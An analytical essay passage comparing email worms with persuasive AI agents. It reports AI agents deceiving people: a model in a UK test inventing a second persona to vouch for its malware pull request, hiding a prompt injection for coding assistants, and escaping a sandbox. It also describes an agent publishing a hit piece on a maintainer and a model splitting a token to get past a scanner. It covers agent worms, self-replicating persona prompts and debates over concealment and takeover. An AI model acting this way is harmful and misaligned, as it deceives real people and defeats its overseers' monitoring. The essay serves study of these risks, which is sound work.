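An AI agent that wins someone's cooperation could use it to spread the files of the model it runs on, the instructions or persona that shape its behaviour, or its access to accounts and computers. By contrast, ILOVEYOU's script was both the program and its instructions, and a message of about 15 kilobytes carried all of it to the next computer.

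A leading model's files can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and running the model requires expensive processors. To spread this way, an agent would need help from someone with access to the files and someone who controls suitable computers, and few people can provide either. Some companies publish their models' files, so an agent running on one of those models would need only the computers.

A persona is the character a chatbot takes on in conversation. Anyone with a chatbot account may be able to recreate one by pasting in a few paragraphs of text. They only have to want to use or post the text, and can do so knowing what it is and without handing over a password. The same text can produce a somewhat different character each time, especially on another company's model.

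Phishers usually want access, and a person has to believe the request is safe to grant it. Gaining access does not copy the agent, but it could help with copying later, because a hijacked mailbox provides new recipients and a hijacked cloud account provides computers to run on.

### A British test that reached real people

In July 2026 an AI agent spent much of a day and a half trying to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, was running the agent and disclosed the episode on 4 August.

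According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are networks that simulate real systems. Each agent had to get into the network and retrieve a piece of protected data. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test.

Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that only selected organisations can use, took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. It put a malicious server online and broke into a GitHub account that another AI agent had created, TechSpot reported. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

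AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking, so that it could measure the most the models could do. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it assumed that models trained to behave well wouldn't need the instruction. It also had no monitoring that could block an action as it happened.

Some agents on the newer, harder range also received, by mistake, the prompt written for the older one, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. Gooding writes in *UK Cyber Test* that in the two most serious runs, this prompt put the intended way into the network off limits. An agent that kept to the rules therefore had almost no way to succeed. But AISI does not think the mistake explains everything, since some agents went outside the test even with the correct instructions.

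### Two invented developers

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after its permitted attempts failed, Mythos 5 noticed a machine in the test network contacting GitHub and looked for software the machine might be downloading. It settled on myNetwork, a network-scanning program whose developer had no connection to AISI, partly because the developer's email address happened to use a domain that also appeared in the test network's records. Mythos 5 expected that if the developer accepted its code, the test network would download and run the new version.

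The agent used the Tor anonymity network and a proxy service to get past GitHub's sign-up checks. It then submitted a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainer can accept or refuse. The change looked like a bug fix but hid a program that would download malware. Under other invented names, the agent sent emails and five file transfers to two developers. Two of the transfers contained malicious code, and the agent used the other three to urge the maintainer to accept the change. AISI could not determine whether anyone opened the transfers. The agent also signed a bug report in Danish for a maintainer who spoke the language.

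The agent also targeted the developer's software. In a bug report on another of the developer's projects, it hid a prompt injection that told AI coding assistants to download and run a script. The text was invisible on the web page, but an assistant reading the report through GitHub's API would have received it.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, came across the code while looking for projects to add to his CV. According to *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, Demir posted a public warning that the pull request contained malware. The agent's account, miraholt31, denied it. A second account, supposedly belonging to a German engineer called Lena Brandt, then joined the discussion and said the code was clean.

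The agent had planned this exchange. According to a summary of its reasoning in AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), it intended to post Brandt's comment a few minutes after its own denial so that the comment would read as "independent feedback rather than coordinated". Miraholt31 then thanked Brandt for verifying the code. The agent also edited its earlier posts, rewrote the project history it had submitted, and claimed that the malicious part was accidentally left over from private testing. It considered starting again under a new identity.

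Email worms borrowed the name of someone the recipient knew. Mythos 5 had no such name, so it invented a second person to agree with the first. This partly worked on Demir, who told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He thought he was arguing with a human. But he had run some of the suspicious code in an isolated container, where it briefly gave the agent control of the container and nothing else. He also asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to check his conclusion, and it agreed.

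The maintainer refused the change "for security reasons". According to AISI's summary, a human maintainer caught the code, but Demir, who had no role in the project, had raised the alarm. Without him, the maintainer would have seen an apparent bug fix, friendly messages and an endorsement. The maintainer might still have read the code and refused the change, and a single attempt is little evidence of how often such pressure would work. AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

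AISI's security team noticed the Tor traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

### What the agents passed to one another

Mythos 5 tried to gain access by deceiving people, and AISI and Anthropic both concluded that it did so to complete its task. None of the actions that AISI highlights involved copying the model's files, and the malware was meant to open a way into the test network, not to move the agent elsewhere.

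One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with directions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found the messages and followed the directions. Unlike the self-replicating prompts in the previous section, these messages offered help, and their readers had good reason to accept because they had the same task. An agent in another run left a GitHub access token, which works like a password, where anyone could read it, and agents in separate runs used it to take over the account.

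The agents made more progress when they didn't need to persuade anyone. The agent that exposed its token also placed code in projects that Dependabot, GitHub's automatic updating service, would process. The code ran in at least 53 of GitHub's containers, although AISI found no sign that it escaped them. GitHub later suspended the account, and the agent posed as a human to appeal.

In an earlier test, run for Anthropic, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store for Python software. Anthropic says the model went to "extensive lengths" to make the upload. The package ran on 15 real systems, and on some of them an automated scanner installed it without anyone deciding to trust it. An agent trying to gain access to computers may have little reason to persuade a maintainer if other machines will run its code automatically.

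### Whether the model knew the people were real

In August, AISI could not say when Mythos 5 had understood that it was acting in the real world. In its reasoning, the model sometimes indicated that it understood this and at other times treated everything as part of the test. AISI and Anthropic each published a closer study on 23 October.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test for AISI as a simulation. They gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would do harm. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked, it said an attack would harm real people. When it continued, it often reasoned on invalid grounds that the targets were simulated.

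According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, whenever the model was wrong about whether its targets were real, it had argued that they weren't. Honest confusion should produce some errors in the other direction too, so AISI called this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model settled on whatever conclusion let it carry on.

The people in these replays were in fact simulated. Mythos 5 may have noticed this, in which case its conclusion was correct even though its stated reasons were not. But in July it had also concluded that real people were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

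Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also used replays, which restarted models from a chosen point in the original transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of its replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13% of theirs, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's rate fell from 83% to 13% when researchers edited its notes before the attack to warn that real people could be hurt. It also reports that once an attack was under way, the model abandoned it in only 2% of replays, or 5% if researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real.

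AISI, by contrast, found that correcting the summary did not reduce the attack rate. Both results can be right if timing matters. AISI's summary described what the model had already done, so its replays may have resembled Anthropic's later ones, in which the attack had started. Anthropic calls the effect "momentum". After several steps, the model's progress notes led it to treat its plan as sound. Some of its reasoning described the maintainers as simulated and other people in the same discussion as real.

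When an agent deals with people, a target might protest that they are real and are being harmed. That protest would come when Mythos 5 was least likely to stop.

It is less clear how far the finding extends to other models. Järviniemi and colleagues saw similar results in models from more than one company, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. Newer models behaved better in the replays, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

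### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

Five months before AISI's test, an agent in ordinary use put public pressure on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun sent the project a pull request with a minor performance improvement. The task was labelled "Good first issue", which projects use for jobs suited to newcomers. Willison wrote that the code was clearly AI-generated, and Shambaugh closed the request.

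The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him. It had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and accused him of prejudice, selfishness and "gatekeeping". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the agent's complaint that he had decided "AI agents aren’t welcome contributors".

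For some days nobody claimed responsibility, while the agent remained active on GitHub. Its operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software by itself. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent ran on OpenClaw, on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and that the operator switched it between several models. He said he had not ordered the post or read it before it appeared, and he apologised to Shambaugh.

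The only evidence for that claim is the word of the operator, who is anonymous and has an obvious reason to play down his part. 404 Media was sceptical of such stories in general, noting that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, contained a lot of human activity presented as the work of AI. Even if the operator is telling the truth, he gave the agent its accounts and let it publish without supervision. The switching between models also makes it hard to tell which company's model wrote the post, or whether other models would have done the same.

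The agent was trying to gain influence, or at least its post served that purpose. According to a copy of his account on Longterm Wiki, Shambaugh saw the post as an attempt to make him accept the code and as a warning about AI agents that might carry out blackmail threats. Accepting the code would have put it into widely used software, but it was a small speed improvement and did not provide a way into anyone's computer. The published accounts do not describe any copying of the agent or its instructions.

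The post also differed from a lure, which is meant to make a request look harmless, because it made refusing more harmful to the target. Shambaugh knew that he was dealing with an AI agent, but this did not protect him from an article that employers and other developers could find by searching his name. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports his concern that such agents separate actions from their consequences, since there may be no identifiable person to hold responsible.

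### Personas that users passed on

Copying is much easier to find in cases from 2025 in which people posted prompts that recreate a chatbot's persona. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) searched by hand through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. Many users had announced that their chatbot had "awakened" as a conscious being. Lopez called the personas "Spiral Personas" because their mystical texts kept returning to spirals and recursion.

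Typically, a user of OpenAI's ChatGPT 4o began posting manifestos on the persona's behalf, signed by both. Many of these pairs of user and persona then started a project, such as a campaign for AI rights, a website or a new discussion forum. Some projects were designed to make copies of the persona. "Seeds" are short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. "Spores" are longer files that describe a particular persona so that a user can restore it later or move it to another company's model. Lopez had the impression that the chatbots often suggested the move themselves.

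Lopez tried a few of the seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half the time they produced the right kind of persona. The test doesn't show how well the seeds work on people, who have to read a seed, decide to try it and then post it again for it to spread.

Lopez calls projects a very consistent development, but CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports them in about 30% of cases. If only 30% of users with a persona pass anything on, each of them would have to bring in more than three others for the personas to keep spreading by this route alone. The real number is higher because many projects did not involve seeds. Nobody in these accounts traced a seed from one user to the next, so there is no basis for estimating a reproduction number.

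The timing suggests that much of the growth came from one version of ChatGPT, with seeds spread by users adding some cases. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a few in the following months and a sudden increase at the start of April, just after OpenAI updated ChatGPT 4o on 27 March. Activity fell in August, when OpenAI withdrew the model. The model also seemed to produce these personas without a seed, which would allow thousands of cases to appear at once among people who had never read each other's posts.

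Lopez argues that the themes arose independently, and cites users who were upset to find other people posting what they had thought were their own discoveries. Their reaction also fits a common source, since people who put similar questions to the same model would get similar answers.

Searching for people who post about their personas also misses those who kept them private or lost interest. Lopez lists heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness, brain injury and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but without a comparison group it is hard to know how much more common these were among these people than among other heavy Reddit posters.

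### Parasites, believers or chain letters

Lopez uses the word "parasite" because most of the personas encouraged false beliefs in their users and got those users to make more personas. A parasite need not intend anything, and Lopez thinks this behaviour most likely emerged without a plan. Lopez also takes seriously the possibilities that the personas have human-like wishes for company and continuity, that they deliberately try to get themselves copied, or even that they are making a clumsy first attempt at a takeover.

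A commenter on the post offered a simpler explanation, that the users are misguided altruists. The commenter argued that people naturally help if they believe a conscious being is in trouble, and that posting odd texts on Reddit is a small sacrifice. The commenter compared Lopez's approach to describing Christians as hosts of a self-replicating text without mentioning that they believe it. Another reader replied that it is still useful to study how the texts spread, because versions that claim to be conscious and deserve rights will spread well whether or not the claims are true.

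These explanations are compatible, because belief explains why a particular person posts a seed, and selection explains why the seeds in circulation contain requests for help. A chain letter that contains a request for copies gets copied more than one that doesn't, even though the letter has no wishes. The personas' many statements about wanting to continue are therefore weak evidence that the model is trying to continue, since users are more likely to save and repost them than statements of indifference to being deleted.

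Some behaviour is harder to explain by what users chose to share. Lopez describes two personas that switched to base64, an encoding that people can't easily read, while their users were copying messages between them. The users had presumably stopped following the conversation but kept pasting it. One Reddit user, quoted by CivAI, joked that "We are being used as copy and paste bots". The decoded messages that Lopez describes were about preserving life and avoiding violence. The exchange shows that people will pass on text they cannot read, as the recipients of ILOVEYOU did.

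Later writers have argued over the parasite comparison. *Persona Parasitology* points out that most of the discussion had used the comparison only to describe, and asks what it would predict. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) praises the post's collection of cases but rejects two of its central claims. Settling the matter would take a different kind of evidence, such as an experiment that shows the same seed to people with different beliefs about AI and records who reposts it.

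The copies in these cases were all text, because the personas ran on AI companies' computers and their users had no access to ChatGPT 4o's model files. When OpenAI withdrew the model on 7 August 2025, some users grieved as if a friend had died, and a public campaign got it back within days. Lopez suspects that future models will learn from that success, and notes that many of the manifestos were explicitly intended for the training data of later systems. Lopez also expects the personas to survive on open models, whose files people can keep and run themselves.

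## Whether email worms are a reason to expect limited damage from persuasive agents

ILOVEYOU caused alarm for a few days and destroyed many people's pictures, and Microsoft changed Outlook the following month. This can look like a reassuring precedent for AI agents that might spread by persuasion or impersonation. The optimistic argument has three premises:

1. A failing system can do only as much harm as its abilities allow, and early systems are weak.
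2. People notice the failure.
3. They change their software and habits before a more capable system fails.

If all three hold every time, no single failure is a disaster and each one leaves people better defended.

### Who argues for learning from early failures

OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for releasing a series of gradually stronger models and learning from each. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company says it once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden jump and treated early models with great caution, for example by initially holding back GPT-2. It now expects steady progress, in which experience with the present system is the best preparation for the next. An earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, argued that a gradual transition also gives people and institutions time to adapt. But OpenAI calls insights from earlier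 models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI. The company had begun limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods, and the model did things that OpenAI's tests had not covered. In one case, it was told to post some results only to Slack, the chat service the company uses, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on such failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. After it restored limited access, it saw no serious evasion of the safeguards for several weeks.

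All three premises held in that case, though OpenAI was dealing with its own model on its own systems. The company warns that the failures its tests miss may have greater consequences as models take on longer tasks.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect organisations to try a system on unimportant work before trusting it with anything that matters. Their example is a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it stole the paperclips or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it more power.

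Narayanan and Kapoor have less faith in training models to refuse harmful requests. A model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether the email is for marketing or phishing, so they think the main defences against phishing should be mail filters, browsers, operating systems and trained users. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, calls this general approach resilience, which means reacting quickly to effects nobody could have predicted.

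### Who denies that early failures teach enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that people cannot learn the most important lesson from early failures. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that researchers can safely test only an AI that could not kill everyone if it tried. A later AI that could kill everyone would have an option the tested one lacked. They compare this to making a co-worker the mock dictator of a town to see whether he could be trusted as dictator of the whole country. He might behave well only because the townspeople could still beat him up and refuse him the job.

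In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) accepts that earlier attempts teach something, but describes how NASA lost the Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. NASA had experience from earlier probes and understood the physics very well. The likely cause was fuel vapour that had leaked into the engine's pipes during eleven months in space, a condition that tests on Earth could not fully reproduce.

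A commenter on that post quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects to "learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error". Another replies that Yudkowsky never denied this, and that the question is whether people will learn enough. That depends on how closely the early failures resemble the later ones, so a general argument can't settle it.

Neither side bases its argument on email worms. OpenAI's two accounts of its safety work do not mention them, and neither does the supplement's chapter on before and after. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss phishing but not email worms. *You can't just unplug superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites ILOVEYOU, but as a reason for pessimism. It argues that unplugging machines did little because the software was already multiplying out of reach. That describes May 2000 poorly, because shutting down mail servers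 did stop copies, though stray ones kept causing infections for more than a year.

### Detection: a patient agent could approach few people

ILOVEYOU was hard to miss because it overwhelmed mail servers and filled inboxes with identical emails. An agent that wrote to one or two people a day would do neither.

However, patience alone does not reduce the number of messages an agent has to send. If each message succeeds with probability p, the agent needs an average of 1/p messages per victim. Suppose 1% of recipients report what they receive. At the 4% opening rate estimated for ILOVEYOU, each victim takes 25 messages, so reaching 1,000 victims would lead to about 250 reports. If half the recipients did what the message asked, reaching 1,000 victims would lead to only about 20. No trial has found a success rate that high for getting people to run a program sent by email, but by this calculation,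 persuasiveness would hide an agent better than patience would.

An agent could still benefit from acting slowly, because the reports would be harder to connect. Everyone who reported ILOVEYOU described the same subject line on the same day. If twenty people reported twenty different messages from different senders over six months, the reports would look like ordinary phishing.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe social media as a field where harm is hard to trace to its source. It is fairly easy to establish that a product failed after a transport accident, but they write that researchers still dispute which harms social media products caused. Harm from an agent's persuasion may be closer to the social media case, because someone who made a bad decision after a long conversation may not suspect the other party.

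A more capable agent might also hide its aims deliberately. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, a critical response to the book, argues that this is unlikely to work for long, because each generation of AI would have to conceal its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The post therefore predicts many visible failures of increasing size before any catastrophe.

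One reply to the post describes how concealment could work anyway. AIs might be able to avoid detection at a much lower level of ability than they would need to seize control. Researchers could then study only the deceptive AIs below that lower level, but their methods would have to work on AIs up to the level needed to seize control. The AIs they caught would also be unrepresentative, because they would be the ones bad at hiding.

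Email worms are not evidence for either view. ILOVEYOU mailed every address it could find on its first run and could not wait for a better opportunity. The AI agents that left their test in July 2026 are slightly more relevant. They made little effort to hide from their testers, yet they acted on the live internet for about three days before the institute's security team stopped them.

Even when people notice a failure, they may disagree about what it means. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, behaved bizarrely in long conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an obvious failure that testing missed and that fortunately did not matter much. The writer Gwern, whom a commenter quotes under *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, was gloomier. Gwern argued that there would be no "warning shots", meaning early, survivable disasters that prompt people to act,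 because one person's warning shot is another's "easily patched minor bug". Microsoft was similarly inconsistent about ILOVEYOU, denying that Outlook had a vulnerability before restricting what the program would do.

### Delay: assistants do not wait to read their mail

An email worm had to wait for people to check their inboxes, which gave administrators time to respond. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post described problems of this kind as a race between how fast a system goes wrong and how fast people can correct it. The commenter's example was the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built before the Second World War. The French expected the Germans to advance more slowly, and their own troops to get into position faster, than they did.

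Messages between assistants could remove most of the wait. The highest reproduction number that Zhang and colleagues estimated for AgentWorm was 4.2, and OpenClaw had about 40,000 active installations. At that rate, if no two agents contacted the same target, the eighth generation of infections would be larger than the number of installations. Reaching it would take eight days if people passed the worm on once a day, but four hours if agents checked for messages every half hour. Most antivirus companies had a signature for ILOVEYOU within 24 hours, which would be much too late for a worm that spread in four.

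The four-hour figure is an extreme case, because real agents would soon be contacting others that already had the worm. Assistants that only write drafts, as in the Morris II tests, would also have to wait for their users to send the messages.

An agent that persuades people still has to wait for them to respond. It can answer a doubtful recipient within seconds, but the recipient may not read the answer until the next morning. The human delay that slowed email worms therefore still applies most to agents that, like ILOVEYOU, rely on people to spread.

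Defenders have become faster too, as Google showed when it cut off the fake Google Docs application within an hour. A company that runs the model behind an agent could likewise cut off every copy at once, but nobody can do that if the agent runs on a downloaded model.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm of that kind at the University of Toronto, though it attacked weaknesses in software rather than persuading people. It ran a freely available language model on the infected computers that had suitable processors, and the other infected machines sent requests to those. In 15 week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 deliberately vulnerable machines, it copied itself to 20.4 of them on average. It also read published warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training, so patching any one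 flaw would not stop it. According to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks*, 44% of its attempts succeeded, and it rewrote a list of forbidden addresses in its own code without being told to. It was not especially fast, averaging about five generations in a week, though the small network left little room for more. Guan and colleagues gave it no means of hiding, and Matsuoka considers it better evidence that such worms can adapt than that they can operate in secret. He adds that patching and dividing up a network would still block its routes. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that several other models could also break into a vulnerable server and copy themselves there. These experiments weaken the hope that a provider could always switch a worm off, but they did not test how many people an agent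 could persuade.

### Repair: people still click, but a click does less

Mail programs and providers blocked dangerous attachments, which reduced what a click could do. Nobody has found a way to stop people from misplacing their trust, and people were still running files sent from their friends' accounts in 2025.

This is the optimists' best evidence from email worms, and it fits what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Their list of defences also includes security training for users, which had little effect in the largest trials.

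The timing is less encouraging, because Melissa did limited harm and was widely noticed, yet more than a year later Outlook still let ILOVEYOU mail itself to the whole address book. The third premise requires people to make the necessary change before a stronger version arrives, and they did not do that after Melissa. Even after the Outlook update, large outbreaks continued until 2004.

AI developers may release new systems closer together. In the two years between the phishing trial with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the British test of July 2026, Anthropic went from that model to Mythos 5, which could invent several people and keep up a deception for more than a day.

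Repairs are also easier when engineers know what went wrong. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA traced it to a probable cause, worn wiring near a leaking coolant line in a cabin full of pure oxygen, and later landed six crews on the Moon. They argue that when an AI misbehaves, its developer can't investigate it that way and just retrains the model until the behaviour becomes rare. Their example is sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. It was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases in which it did serious harm.

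Like the Apollo 1 capsule after its fire, ILOVEYOU could be examined directly, because anyone could read its code. By contrast, AISI and Anthropic still disagree about why newer models behave better than Mythos 5.

The objection is strong against repairs to the model itself but much weaker against limits on what an agent may do. An owner can remove an agent's permission to send messages without understanding the model, just as administrators blocked .vbs files without having to understand why people opened the attachments.

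Such limits are a bigger drawback for agents than they were for email. Few people needed to send each other scripts, but an email assistant that can't send mail or change files has lost much of its purpose. An agent may also find a way around a limit. In OpenAI's internal trial, a scanner spotted an authentication token, a code that works like a password, and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together when the program ran, and its reasoning made clear that it did this to get past the scanner. An email worm couldn't revise itself this way, so a person had to write a new one.

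A failure can also damage the means of repair. In 1982 NASA sent new battery software to its Viking 1 lander on Mars and accidentally overwrote the software that aimed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact. American agencies that turned off their email in May 2000 missed the government's emailed warnings, but their staff could still use the telephone. If an organisation uses copies of one AI model both to do its work and to watch for problems, a message that deceives the copy doing the work may also deceive the copy watching it, and people will need some other way to find out.

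A repair also can't always retrieve information that has already escaped. An OpenAI model published a post on GitHub against instructions, describing a better way to train a small language model for a public contest. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had come across the post while another company was testing the model on the same task. The information was harmless, but stolen passwords or a self-replicating prompt could have spread the same way.

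### Payload: modest damage is weak evidence of a ceiling

Bishop pointed out that ILOVEYOU could have carried a far more destructive payload, so it did less damage than it could have. The first premise is about the most harm a system could do, and the actual harm from an outbreak only gives a minimum for that.

Other worms did far more damage than ILOVEYOU. NotPetya caused over 10 billion dollars of damage in 2017, according to the estimate that Guan and colleagues cite, about as much as the press once claimed for ILOVEYOU. Because NotPetya was not an email worm that relied on trust, we can't infer from it what persuasion would achieve, but it does show that ILOVEYOU's damage is a poor guide to worms in general.

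Optimists can reply that most of the well-known email worms left their victims' computers working, and that criminals who wanted to use those computers had good reason not to break them. The same motive should restrain criminals who use AI agents. But it would not restrain a government that wanted to cause damage, or an agent that harmed people while carrying out a task that its owner thought was safe.

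An agent could also choose a different payload for each victim, so it could cause large losses even with few victims. ILOVEYOU ran the same payload on an accountant's computer as on a student's, but an agent in the accountant's mailbox could ask for a payment. The fraudsters who targeted Arup deceived one employee and took more than 300 times the US Army's estimate of what ILOVEYOU had cost it.

Luck can also limit damage. When OpenAI replayed its model's earlier failures with new safeguards in place, the safeguards missed a few. In one of the missed failures, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine. The command timed out before it ran, and OpenAI classed the incident as low-severity.

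Yudkowsky and Soares raise the more basic problem that harm may not grow in proportion to ability. They point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Email worms show a similar sudden change on a much smaller scale. If a worm mails 50 people from each computer and 1.8% of them open it, R is 0.9 and the average outbreak ends after ten infections. If 4% open it, R is 2 and a large outbreak could reach about 80% of the population. Someone who had seen only a few outbreaks of the weaker worm might think the danger was trivial, even though a modestly better lure would be enough to make large outbreaks possible. Measuring R in small outbreaks would give some warning that counting victims would not.

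### Where the two sides' predictions differ

Limited damage from the next few persuasive agents would not settle the dispute, because both sides could expect it. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with an AI that could defeat every attempt to stop it, and they think any clear disaster before such an AI exists would come from a much weaker system. Their predictions differ from the optimists' on narrower questions.

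Forecasts differ on how failures will change as models improve. *A non-review* predicts that any tendency to act covertly will grow or shrink gradually from one generation to the next, and that people will see it well before it becomes catastrophic. Yudkowsky and Soares think there may be no unambiguous alarm while AI is still weak enough to be safe. A fall in reported incidents would fit both views, since the agents might be behaving better or hiding better. Searching old records for deceptions that nobody caught at the time would be more informative. If investigators keep finding them, and find more with each new model, then *A non-review* is wrong about how readily people will detect covert behavior.

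The two sides also disagree about whether a remedy developed on one model will work on the next. An optimist should be willing to predict the result from the trend across earlier models, and a critic should expect that trend to break at some point. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 attacked far less often if its notes included an advance warning that real people could be hurt. Researchers could write down the effect they expect the same warning to have on the model's successors before they test it. One critic who replied to *A non-review* asked for a higher standard, saying that developers should get failure rates near zero on today's safety tests before they build anything more capable.

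The last disagreement is about how people respond to a warning. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to ignore it or draw the wrong lesson, and point out that the COVID pandemic did not lead governments to ban the riskiest virus research. The optimists expect something more like the Outlook update, but adopted faster. Zhang and colleagues found no OpenClaw configuration file with the sandbox turned on, and anyone can repeat their count after the first serious outbreak to see whether that has changed.
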